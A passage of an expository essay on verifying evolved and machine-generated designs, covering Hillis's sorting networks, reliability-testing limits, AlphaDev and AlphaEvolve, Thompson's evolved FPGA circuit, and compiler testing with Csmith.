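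Four inputs allow $2^4 = 16$ binary strings, and the full network sorts all of them. Without its last comparator, it sorts 12 and fails on 0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010. Testing all 16 strings is certain to reveal the fault, whereas testing one at random misses it three times out of four.

For 16 inputs there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ strings of zeros and ones. Running them all through a network of 61 comparators takes about four million comparisons, which is trivial for a computer, and settles whether the network sorts correctly. A specification is a statement of what a system must do, precise enough to check its behaviour against. Verification is showing, by proof or exhaustive checking, that the system meets its specification. Here verification needs no insight into the design, and it covers every change of conditions that could matter, because the result holds for every list of 16 numbers.

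The tester still has to know that the object being tested is a network of comparators, because an ordinary program could sort every string of zeros and ones and still fail whenever the number 7 appears. The test therefore depends on someone understanding the kind of object the search produces and having proved the theorem about it. Knowledge of this kind also exposed the corridor problem with Mitchell's robot Robby.

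Complete checking also becomes expensive quickly, since every extra input doubles the number of strings:

| Inputs | Possible orders of different numbers | Strings of zeros and ones | Time at a billion strings a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 16 | Almost none |
| 16 | $2.1 \times 10^{13}$ | 65,536 | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 32 | $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{9}$ | About 4 seconds |
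| 64 | $1.3 \times 10^{89}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | About 585 years |

With 64 inputs, trying every string is no longer practical even with the theorem, so being certain that the network works requires reasoning about how it is built.

### Hillis's aeroplane

Hillis wanted to go beyond sorting and evolve the enormous programs that fly aeroplanes, with parasites that would try to crash the plane. He told Kelly that he would rather fly on a plane running software evolved this way than on one running software he had written himself. He argued that software that survived thousands of full-time adversaries would have been ruthlessly tested.

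A flight program has too many possible cases to list, because it takes in new readings many times a second and its response may depend on earlier ones. Testers can only sample its behaviour. If the program fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-pn}$. This drops to 5% when $pn = \ln 20 \approx 3$. So after $n$ trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

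Three thousand clean trials therefore support a claim of less than one failure in a thousand. Aviation needs a much lower failure rate. To show that software fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would still take more than three centuries.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA's Langley Research Center. They considered a requirement of one failure per billion ten-hour flights. A program that just met it would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. If 10,000 copies ran at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years.

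They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to keep removing bugs and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after testers removed the first bug, and on fewer than 0.1% after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

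The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson ran a million inputs through 27 separately written versions of a program and found far more joint failures than there would be if the failures were independent. Even with better versions, joint failures could be much too frequent for safety and still too rare for any feasible test to reveal. The safety-engineering paper *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also notes that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

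These limits apply equally to software that people write, if testers treat it as a black box. Hillis claimed only that evolved software would contain fewer bugs than his own, and he may have been right. Parasites evolve to expose weaknesses, so they find faults better than random tests do.

But survival against parasites doesn't give a failure rate. The $3/n$ formula assumes that the trials resemble real flights, and selection among parasites favours unusual cases. Parasites can also miss rare faults, which are the main concern when the allowed rate is one failure in a billion hours. Selection can improve a parasite only if some of its tests already make the software fail, or come close in a way that the score reflects. Hillis's scoring gives zero to a test that misses a fault, however narrowly, so it can't guide parasites towards a fault that appears only under one rare combination of readings.

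So Hillis had a reason to prefer the evolved program to his own, but no way to show that either was safe enough to trust with passengers. Butler and Finelli concluded that at this level of reliability, the choice between methods must rest on extrapolation or on reasoning that experiments cannot confirm. Engineers can reason about a program when they know why its parts are there, or when they have a machine-checked proof that covers every input. Otherwise they have only the test record, which is too short to establish that level of reliability.

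### Which software should evolve

John Regehr, a computer scientist whose group looks for bugs in compilers, proposed a rule for when evolution is acceptable. He was responding to an award-winning 2009 paper by Weimer, Nguyen, Le Goues and Forrest that used a genetic algorithm to repair faulty programs. The algorithm mutates the code, mainly around the suspected fault, until the program passes both the test that exposed the bug and the older tests. This reminded Regehr of students who tweak their homework more or less at random until it passes, and who at best end up with convoluted code that works on the test cases but fails on others.

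In his final rule, software may evolve if people can treat it as a black box and verify from outside that it is correct. Program logic should not evolve if human developers must understand, modify, analyse and especially maintain it. He had first thought that only non-critical software may evolve, but he dropped that idea because evolution is fine for some parts of a car's engine control, such as the valve timings, and wrong for some programs whose failure would hurt nobody.

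A sorting network for 16 inputs passes this test easily. Regehr also accepted using evolution to tune an operating system's policy for moving data in and out of memory, since a poor policy slows the machine down without breaking it. He thought evolving repairs to a compiler's core logic was a terrible idea, and offered a public apology and several beers if anyone could get five evolved patches accepted into GCC or LLVM, two major compilers.

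One of Regehr's readers raised a further difficulty, arguing that no fixed set of tests of practical size can represent the inputs that security software faces, because an adversary can study the program and then choose an input that breaks it. Engine valves, by contrast, meet much the same range of conditions year after year, so a large enough sample of those conditions is a good guide to future performance. The $3/n$ bound also fails against an adversary, because someone who knows where a fault is can trigger it every time, even if it turns up only once in a billion random inputs. A fully checked sorting network is safe from such attacks because the 65,536 cases already cover every possible one.

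Even a perfectly verified evolved system may be hard to build on. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson called this problem "subsystem inscrutability" in MIT Technology Review's *Technology Design or Evolution?* (2006). Engineers understand the subsystems of a designed system and can reuse them elsewhere, but they know an evolved system only by its inputs and outputs. They can't divide it into parts without serious reverse engineering, and they can't move a part into another system until they understand how the parts connect.

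An engineer can put Hillis's whole network into any device that needs to sort 16 numbers, because only its outside behaviour matters there. But nobody can say what its fortieth comparator would be useful for in another network. Bose and Nelson's method uses four more comparators to sort 16 numbers, but it is the better guide for sorting a different quantity of numbers. Some evolved hardware may not transfer even as a whole, as with a circuit that worked on only one chip.

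Jurvetson went further and claimed that even if Hillis had analysed his sorter, he would have learned little about evolved artefacts in general. But researchers have since analysed other machine-made sorting programs and learned something they could use elsewhere.

### AlphaDev's missing instruction

AlphaDev, a system from DeepMind, treats writing a sorting program as a single-player game. It adds one machine instruction per move and earns rewards for sorting test lists correctly and for keeping the program short or fast. A neural network trained on earlier games guides the search, so AlphaDev is not a genetic algorithm. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports that it found a way to sort three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. The researchers tested the candidates on every order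 of three numbers. They also ran a brute-force search, which took more than three days and showed that no shorter program exists.

They then worked out why AlphaDev's program needs one fewer instruction. The last part of the human version takes three values, A, B and C, and puts the smallest first. AlphaDev's program puts the smaller of A and B first and ignores C. This works only because an earlier step has already made sure that B is no larger than C, so the smaller of A and B is also the smallest of the three.

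Mankowitz and colleagues call this the swap move. It works in all similar arrangements, which occur in sorting networks of various sizes. In a network for eight numbers, the researchers found another shortcut, the copy move, which also drops a value that earlier comparisons have made irrelevant. So reverse engineering produced reusable knowledge, at least for programs this short. Hillis's network has 61 comparators, which may depend on one another in more complicated ways.

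The researchers also translated AlphaDev's routines for three, four and five numbers from machine instructions into C++, which programmers can read more easily. For five numbers they used a 43-instruction routine, although AlphaDev had found one with 42, because the longer one led to more efficient C++. After a review, LLVM, one of the projects in Regehr's challenge, added the new code to its standard C++ library. The code doesn't meet the challenge, since it was not evolved and did not fix a compiler bug, but it fits his rule well. People could verify the routines from outside, and they could maintain them because someone had worked out how they operated. One of Regehr's readers had suggested much the same approach for evolved patches, which was to use the patch as a clue to the bug and then write something better.

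### Evolved code that people can read

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is an evolutionary system that uses language models to mutate programs. It keeps a collection of programs, prompts a language model to change some of the better ones, and scores the results. The user normally supplies the fitness function, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

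One of its products is a rule for Google's data centres, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, print in full. It is seven lines long. When a computing job arrives, a scheduler called Borg has to choose a machine for it. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that the job would use, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The rule gives the machine the score

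$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and, other things being equal, the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The two fractions add up to 2 when $c$ and $m$ are equal, and to more when they are not, so the rule also favours machines where the job would use both resources evenly. A job that would take half of each scores −3. On a machine where it would take 90% of the processing capacity and 10% of the memory, it scores about −10, and rightly so, because most of that machine's free memory would then sit idle with too little processing power left to use it.

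Someone who reads the formula can also see that it divides by zero if a job asks for no memory, a problem that testing might miss. Presumably every real job asks for some memory, but a reader can check that before the error causes trouble.

Besides reading the rule, Novikov and colleagues tested it on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen. Measurements after it went live confirmed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. They also limited the harm it could do by having it rank only machines that Borg had already found able to run the job. A bad ranking wastes capacity but cannot send a job to a machine that can't run it. They chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning partly because engineers can interpret, predict and debug code more easily. Google DeepMind's announcement (2025) listed the same advantages under the heading of "human-readable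 code". By then the rule had been in use for over a year.

Some of AlphaEvolve's other output is much harder to read. Novikov and colleagues also had it edit compiler-generated code in a form meant for debugging rather than editing. Its changes made a key component of a language model run 32% faster. The system checked each change on random inputs during the search, but before accepting the final version, Google had human experts confirm that it was correct for all possible inputs.

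Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describing a later circuit design as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that engineers built it into the next generation of Google's AI chips. A counterintuitive design may still have an explanation. AlphaDev's missing instruction also looked wrong until the researchers remembered the earlier comparison.

Being able to read code, as Hillis could read every line of his programs, is also different from knowing why it is the way it is. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, analysed 121 runs of four such systems. The most common change was adjusting numerical settings. On mathematical tasks, the best program was typically a third longer than the starting program and had 70% more numbers written into it. A reader can follow a line that sets a value to 0.37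 without knowing why it isn't 0.4, and the only reason may be that 0.37 scored better. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines were exact copies of lines deleted earlier.

Pelleriti and colleagues also rescored programs from competitive programming tasks on private tests that the search had never used. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that their programs improved on the public tests without a matching improvement on the private ones. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its public score while its private rating fell by 1,610 points, whereas OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private points. The public score alone would not have revealed this difference, but the private tests did so without anyone having to understand the programs.

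The people who use these systems still have to understand a lot about what they want. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working with AlphaEvolve to discover the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. Hillis didn't have this problem with sorting, because "every list comes out in order" fully defines a correct result.

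## An evolved circuit that worked on one chip: what testing misses

Temperature, supply voltage and surrounding components can change what a real comparator does, even if its design on paper works at any temperature. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, reported an experiment in which a genetic algorithm scored circuits on an actual chip. Those physical conditions were therefore part of every test, although the fitness function included none of them.

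### Telling two tones apart without a clock

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, a chip that its user can rewire by writing new settings into its memory. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the chip he used as a grid of 64 × 64 cells. Each cell can combine signals from its four neighbours by a simple logical rule, or pass them on. He limited the search to a 10 × 10 corner of the grid. Each cell takes 18 bits to set up, so a string of 1,800 bits describes a whole circuit.

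The circuit had to tell a tone of 1 kHz from one of 10 kHz, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, because the circuit could count ticks while the input stayed high. Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task was impossible. A cell passes a signal on in under five nanoseconds, so a chain of all 100 cells would delay it by less than half a microsecond, but one cycle of the slower tone lasts 1,000 microseconds.

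The search began with 50 random strings. A desktop computer loaded each one onto the chip and played it ten half-second tones, five of each pitch, in random order. For each tone $t$, a simple device added up the output voltage to give a reading $i_t$. The fitness was proportional to

$$\left|\,k_1\sum_{\text{1 kHz}} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{\text{10 kHz}} i_t\,\right|,$$

which is large when the output is high for one tone and low for the other. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ differ by less than 1%, but the difference matters. With equal constants, a circuit that merely connected its input to its output earned a small score, because of a quirk in how the device measured the two tones, and the search never got past such circuits. Thompson chose constants that gave them zero. An earlier fitness function, which only checked whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, had also failed, because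 it gave no credit for small improvements.

The search carried the best circuit of each generation unchanged into the next and bred the other 49, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. At five seconds a test, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project.

In the first generation, the best circuit put out 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one was more or less copying its input. By generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that Thompson thought would seem absurd to a digital designer. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and the output then looked perfect on the oscilloscope. Another thousand generations brought no visible change.

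To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson wrote a program that froze cells at constant values and left them frozen if the circuit worked just as well. 32 cells remained unfrozen. A few had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet freezing them made the circuit worse. Freezing one of these crippled the circuit, even though no other cell received the result it computed. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

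### Warmer, colder and somewhere else

The circuit worked well on tones that had not been used to evolve it. Its output stayed at 5 volts for all tones above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for all tones below 1.6 kHz, which left a wide margin around both test tones.

The circuit was less reliable outside the temperatures at which it had evolved. During evolution the chip had stayed within five degrees of about 31°C, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. The output for the high tone began to drop briefly to 0 volts when the chip was hot, and the output for the low tone began to jump to 5 volts when it was cold. The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended entirely on the physical behaviour of its components, whose resistance, capacitance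 and signal delays all vary with temperature.

Thompson also loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip, where the score of the previously fittest circuit fell by about 7%. The circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same model. The search had fitted it to the delays and capacitances of one piece of silicon, and these differ slightly between any two pieces.

An evolved circuit can depend on its original chip much more than Thompson's did. Xilinx stopped making Thompson's kind of chip, and other manufacturers kept their formats secret, so for nearly two decades nobody could run such experiments on an FPGA. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, revived the method on a newer chip with a simpler task, producing pulses at a set frequency. They then loaded their best evolved circuit onto three more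 chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third gave a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output died. A simple oscillator they designed by hand ran on all four chips they tried, at frequencies within about 6% of one another.

Engineers normally make circuits work on every chip by giving up much of what a chip can do. Gordon and Bentley explain in *On Evolvable Hardware* that a logic gate is an amplifier whose output takes a moment to settle at high or low. Designers make sure that nothing depends on the output until it has settled, usually by letting signals move on only when a clock ticks. A slightly slow gate then gives the same answer as a fast one, and the manufacturer can guarantee the result over a stated range of temperatures. Thompson deliberately left out these rules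 to see what a search could do with the full physical behaviour of the silicon, including how gates behave before they settle, which differs between supposedly identical chips.

Thompson's search tested circuits with about 2.5 million tones, all on the same corner of the same chip. The tests therefore gave no information about other chips, and ten times as many tones would have given none either. Thompson couldn't test every case that mattered, as testers can with a sorting network, because nobody had a list of everything that could vary in his laboratory.

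Layzell, a colleague of Thompson's, and Jon Bird tried to evolve a circuit that produced a certain frequency, and expected one with internal feedback loops. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), the winning circuit instead acted as a radio, picking up the hum of a nearby computer and passing it to the oscilloscope. Layzell told the magazine that he reacted with "a mixture of respect and humor". *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* connects the experiment with how new sense organs arise in nature; the ear bones of mammals, for example, began as parts of the jaw. But a circuit that needs a nearby computer to supply its signal is useless as an engineering product, and the score did not reveal that dependence.

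Testing in a simulator doesn't avoid this, because a simulator has its own peculiarities. Gordon and Bentley describe how John Koza and his colleagues evolved many circuits in software but could not build some of them, because those circuits relied on behaviour that was possible in the simulator but not in real components. Simulators often permit extremely high currents, for example.

### Timing a pulse while switched off

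Thompson and Layzell later tried to work out how the tone circuit operated. They began by treating its cells as ordinary logic gates, although they knew this was only partly true, and drew a logic diagram with three parts, A, B and C. The diagram contained feedback loops of a kind that digital designers avoid. Some gates can stop such a loop. An AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 whatever its other input is, so no signal can circulate through it. Whenever the circuit's input goes high, gates like this stop every loop in A and B, and both parts stop changing within 20 nanoseconds. Part C, which drives the output, holds its value.

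So none of the circuit's gates switch during the high half of each cycle, which lasts 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 for the high tone. Yet Thompson and Layzell found that the output depends on the length of this half. Within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low again, the output is at the right level for the pulse that has just ended, so something in the circuit tracks the pulse's length while the gates are inactive.

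They found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to an outside pin one at a time and saw no activity during a pulse, though the routing sometimes altered or destroyed the behaviour. They also built a detector on the chip for pulses too short to see from outside, and it found none. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips ever reproduced the circuit's success.

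Thompson and Layzell found a better clue by going back through the run to the first circuit that responded to pitch at all. It oscillated at one frequency after a long pulse and at another after a short one. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the same frequency, yet the two had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had changed only details such as the source of a cell's unused input. The new circuit's sensitivity to pulse length must therefore come from some physical property that a logic diagram leaves out. They guessed that a stray capacitance slowly charges or drains during the pulse and leaves part A in a slightly different starting state, but they could not confirm it.

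They understood the rest quite well. After a pulse, part A begins to oscillate in a way that depends on its starting state, and B and C turn the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation into a steady output. This works only if the delays on the wires from A are just right. The puzzling disconnected cells lie on or next to those wires and adjust the delays.

Even simple systems with feedback can behave normally for a long time and then suddenly switch to another kind of behaviour. A search that tests each circuit for five seconds can't detect this, so a user would have reason to worry about leaving the circuit running for a year. Even with an incomplete explanation, Thompson and Layzell could conclude that slow failures of this kind were very unlikely in this circuit, because every high pulse puts the gates back into the same fixed state and trouble has little chance to build up from one cycle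 to the next.

Their analysis couldn't do the same for a new chip or a hot day. They had identified every part of the mechanism except the timing, which is the part most likely to differ between chips. If they had found, say, a particular stray capacitance, an engineer could have measured it on every chip or replaced it with a proper capacitor.

### Changing the tests instead

Before anyone knew how the first circuit worked, Thompson had a plan for making his circuits robust. He would score every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, each held at a different temperature, and vary the supply voltage. A circuit that depended on the peculiarities of one chip would do badly on the others. The chips could run side by side, so the search would take no longer.

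Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, put the idea into practice with a test rig he called the Evolvatron. According to Gordon and Bentley, he evolved the final population from the tone experiment further on five chips, which he kept at the limits of the conditions he wanted the circuit to withstand. The circuits became reasonably robust in four cases out of five. A circuit that worked at the limits was not guaranteed to work everywhere between them, but apparently most did.

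To do this, Thompson had to know what varies between one place of use and another, and by how much, but not what any cell was for. His list included temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture, packaging, nearby electronics, the load on the output and the circuit's position on the chip. He drew it partly from general knowledge of electronics and partly from watching the first circuit get worse. Someone who left nearby electronics off the list could have evolved another radio, and would have discovered the omission only after moving the circuit away from the computer.

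Analysis has almost the opposite requirements. Thompson and Layzell needed knowledge of how the chip's gates work, access to signals inside it, and saved copies of the circuit's ancestors, but they didn't need to guess which conditions would cause trouble. On this evidence, neither method could have replaced the other, because analysis taught them something about long periods of use that no five-second test could have shown, while the wider tests dealt with heat and manufacturing differences, where the analysis had stopped making progress.

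Wider tests don't always produce a general solution. Gordon and Bentley describe Miller and Thomson's attempts to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, testing it on only some of the possible inputs. The circuits failed on the other inputs, even when the researchers drew a new random set of test cases every generation. Testing at different temperatures generalizes better, probably because temperature acts gradually. A circuit that works at both 0°C and 60°C probably works at 30°C, but one that gets 5 × 6 right may still get 5 × 7 wrong. The multiplier has only 64 possible inputs, so it makes sense to test them all.

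Another option is to use different circuits for different conditions. Tech Briefs describes an AND gate evolved for 27°C that gave a growing false response as researchers heated it towards 180°C. They evolved another gate for 180°C, and the proposal was to cover a very wide temperature range with several circuits, each handling a small part. That takes even less insight, but somebody still has to know that temperature is the condition to monitor.

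### Parts that don't have separate jobs

The tone circuit was hard to explain partly because it was unfamiliar. *Understanding non-modular functionality*, by the University of Helsinki philosophers Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen, offers a more specific reason drawn from genetic algorithms. They start from what understanding is for. Following the philosopher James Woodward, they hold that someone understands a system if they can correctly work out what would happen if something in it were different, and that the feeling of having grasped it doesn't count.

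People usually come to understand a system by splitting its overall task into smaller ones, splitting the system into parts, and trying to match parts to tasks. This works if the system is modular, meaning that a change to one part has limited and traceable effects on the others. If every local change has effects everywhere, removing a part doesn't show what it contributes, because its removal also changes what the other parts do.

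Their example is Robby, the can-collecting robot, which they evolved again. Their best Robby also left cans as markers, and when the grid was mostly empty, it followed the walls, turned inwards when it saw a can, and then went back to the south wall. A person can describe both habits, but no section of its 243 numbers is devoted to either, because the same numbers produce both. Leaving a can behind raises the score only because of how the robot moves afterwards. To judge whether changing one number would raise or lower the score, one has to consider most of the others.

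Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen (2013), in *Evolution and Modularity*, also report that adding a few walls at random made his average score collapse. Presumably some of the new walls caused the same trouble as a narrow corridor, and others interrupted his route around the edge.

The tone circuit has the same problem in physical form. Someone who froze the disconnected cell and saw the circuit fail might conclude that the cell computes something important, when it actually affects the delay on a wire. Thompson's freezing program had a related problem in one corner of the circuit, where freezing any one of several cells did too little harm for the program to detect. It therefore froze them all, which made the circuit noticeably worse. Thompson had to determine which of those cells mattered by watching the oscilloscope himself.

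Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen conclude that evolution can produce designs that are in principle beyond the understanding of people without aids. The words "without aids" are important because a computer can score all 1,458 ways to change one of Robby's 243 numbers, each of which has six alternatives, and the million or so ways to change two. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen accept this, and suggest that a person and a computer together can count as the one who understands.

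A table of a million scores shows what would happen after each change, but not how the parts produce the behaviour. Its owner can use it to predict and control the system, like the operator in Ashby's textbook, without comprehending it. A person could still look for patterns in the table, and might reach an explanation that way.

For the tone circuit, even filling in the table is slow, because simulation doesn't work and each answer takes five seconds on the real chip. Trying every change to a single bit would take two and a half hours. Every pair of changes would take about three months, and every set of three about 150 years, all for one chip at one temperature. Thompson and Layzell avoided most of this work because the circuit was partly modular. Part C held the output, and they could explain how B and C used the signal from A without knowing where A's starting state came from. So the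 non-modular design made this circuit harder to understand and left part of it unexplained, but it didn't make understanding impossible.

Evolution does not always produce such tangles. In their 2013 paper, Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen stress that their argument is conditional and note that many biological control networks do have modules with recognisable functions. They cite Kashtan and Alon, who evolved circuits for changing goals that were always built from the same smaller goals. Those circuits tended to become modular, since a circuit with a separate part for each smaller goal can adapt to a change by altering one part. When Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen changed Robby's surroundings in stages, from no walls to walls and then to obstacles, he learned faster. But the early stages could also eliminate variety from the population, and the search then never reached the best strategy for the final task.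 Designers who want a modular system may therefore have to accept one that performs less well.

All this makes it risky to repair an evolved system by hand, because an engineer who changes one cell to fix one fault can't assume that the rest will still work as before. Running the search again avoids the problem because it scores the whole circuit after every change. When Thompson moved his population to the new corner of the chip, 100 more generations, or about seven hours of testing, restored perfect performance without anyone having to find out what had gone wrong.

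However, the repaired circuit was fitted to its new corner. When Thompson moved the population back, the circuit that had been best in the new position did worse in the old one. After such a repair, an engineer has to repeat the earlier tests, including those the system passed.

Thompson had some protection against this because he kept the whole population instead of only the best circuit. When he first moved the circuits to a new corner, another of the 50 immediately came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and when he moved them back, another worked perfectly in the old corner. Layzell later found that populations often contain a circuit that still works when a fault disables the best one, because some members preserve traces of an older, different design.

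## Compilers: why programmers trust machine code they never read

Nobody can fully explain the tone circuit, which is a good reason for an engineer to hesitate before using it. Yet the same engineer probably runs programs all day without having read their machine instructions. A compiler produced those instructions from source code, the text that programmers write, and almost no programmer inspects the result. People still say that programmers control their programs. Defenders of evolved and learned systems can argue that if this is true, control doesn't require reading the mechanism that runs, so it seems unfair to demand that reading from someone who evolves a circuit or trains a network.

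The conclusion about reading is correct. Whether it helps the owner of an evolved circuit depends on why programmers can afford not to read.

### Three lines of C

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, give a function in the programming language C that is small enough to follow all the way down:

```
void bar(void) {
    y |= 255;
}
```

Here `y` is a whole number stored in 32 bits, or four bytes. In binary, 255 is eight ones, so `y |= 255` sets the lowest eight bits of `y` to one and leaves the other 24 unchanged. If `y` is 1,000, which is 3 × 256 + 232, it becomes 3 × 256 + 255, or 1,023.

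A plain translation would copy all four bytes of `y` into the processor, set the eight bits, and copy the four bytes back. But only the lowest byte can change, and it ends up as eight ones whatever it held before, so there is no need to look at it first. For the x86 processors found in many PCs, an optimising compiler may therefore produce just this:

```
movb $-1, y
ret
```

The first instruction writes one byte and the second returns to the rest of the program. The compiler has replaced 255 with −1 because the processor represents both as a byte of eight ones.

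A programmer who knows C can predict that 1,000 will become 1,023 under any correct compiler. The source code doesn't show that the program never reads `y`, or how long the operation takes, but usually nobody needs to know.

The shortcut is safe only in some contexts, so the compiler has to check the surrounding code before using it. Yang and colleagues describe an optimisation as an analysis, a safety check and a transformation, and they most often traced the errors they found to the safety check. In one case, LLVM used a similar one-byte shortcut even though another instruction had changed the variable in the meantime. The programmer's prediction, though correct under the rules of C, would then not have matched what the compiled program did.

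### What the trust rests on

The prediction of 1,023 comes from the published C standard, which specifies what a program must do but not how it must do it. Without the standard, nobody could call LLVM's shortcut an error, because there would be nothing to check the machine code against.

The language definition also limits what it guarantees. The 1999 version of the C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, for which a compiler may produce anything. One is adding 1 to the largest signed integer. Yang and colleagues found that several compilers treated `(x+1)>x` as true for every `x`, while also computing the largest integer plus one as the smallest integer. A programmer who reasons from either ordinary arithmetic or the processor's arithmetic will get one of these two results wrong. In Google's Native Client, a routine tidying of the code introduced a different undefined operation,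 which allowed the compiler to turn a safety check into an instruction that did nothing. Reading the machine code would have exposed the problem, but so would knowing the rule that made the operation undefined.

Compilers also work in small steps. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) compares a compiler to a conveyor belt. The compiler splits the source into tokens, builds a tree from them, converts the tree into a form that suits well-known optimising algorithms, and maps the result to machine code. People can explain each stage's purpose and examine its output before the next stage begins.

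Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) puts more weight on determinism. It argues that a compiler translates faithfully, while a language model may return different code for the same request. Determinism helps, because an error that happens every time is easier to find, but it can't explain the trust alone. Turing's small program on the Manchester computer was deterministic, yet nobody could predict its behavior from outside. Hillis's sorting networks also do the same thing every time, though nobody knows why they work.

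When something goes wrong, a programmer can usually find someone who understands the relevant layer. Made of Bugs' *Computers can be understood* accepts that no one understands everything between the silicon and a web application, but maintains that people can understand any one layer as deeply as a given purpose requires. Its author met engineers on the Solaris operating system who aimed to find the cause of every crash in the system's core from a single crash report. This understanding is spread among many people whom a programmer can consult when needed, but the owner of the tone circuit has no one to consult.

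Finally, popular compilers have millions of users, and some of them would soon report a fault that affected common code. The remaining faults are those that common code doesn't trigger.

### A million random programs

Yang, Regehr and colleagues looked for those faults with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Csmith has to avoid all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, and its programs must not depend on 52 other kinds of behaviour where the standard lets compilers choose among several options. Each program therefore has only one correct result, and it prints a number that summarises the final values of its variables. The testers compile the program with several compilers and compare the printed numbers, so they don't have to work out the right answer beforehand. If the numbers differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more compilers a majority vote usually shows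 which.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) describes three years of testing in which researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the makers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of theirs the highest priority, which meant they had to be fixed before a new version could be released. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The version of GCC that shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux compiled a five-line function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255. Switching off optimisation, the usual advice to programmers who suspect the compiler, did not prevent the error.

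These results are alarming, but the test programs were deliberately strange. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran a million of them through successive versions of GCC and LLVM. GCC's rate of wrong code stayed below 0.05% in every version, although one version of LLVM reached 7.5%. Crashes became at least a thousand times rarer over the versions tested. But on at least eight occasions, application developers independently ran into a wrong-code bug that Csmith had already found.

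The compilers' own test suites had missed these bugs even though they ran the faulty code. Adding 10,000 random programs to GCC's tests raised the share of lines of GCC's code that the tests ran from 75.1% to only 75.6%. A line can run thousands of times without the combination of conditions that makes it fail.

Finding bugs by comparing compilers' outputs depends on the compilers failing differently. Butler and Finelli had reason to doubt this, because some of Knight and Leveson's 27 versions of a program had failed together. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer to a Csmith program. They suspect this is because most bugs arise while a compiler works on its internal form of the program, and those forms differ a lot between compilers.

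### Since 2025

Csmith now finds few bugs. *RVISmith* (2025) reports that Csmith found none in a one-week experiment with recent versions of GCC and LLVM, while a tester aimed at newer processor features found several. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) had already warned against treating such a result as proof that a compiler is correct. A random generator tends to produce certain kinds of programs, and it stops finding bugs once it has found the ones those programs can trigger.

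Other test generators keep finding more compiler bugs. In *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, Ni and Li (2025) used a language model to turn functions from 146 open-source projects into small, valid building blocks, then joined these into much larger test programs. They found 66 bugs in GCC and LLVM, including 30 miscompilations, where the compiler silently produced wrong code. Developers had fixed 56 of the 66 by publication.

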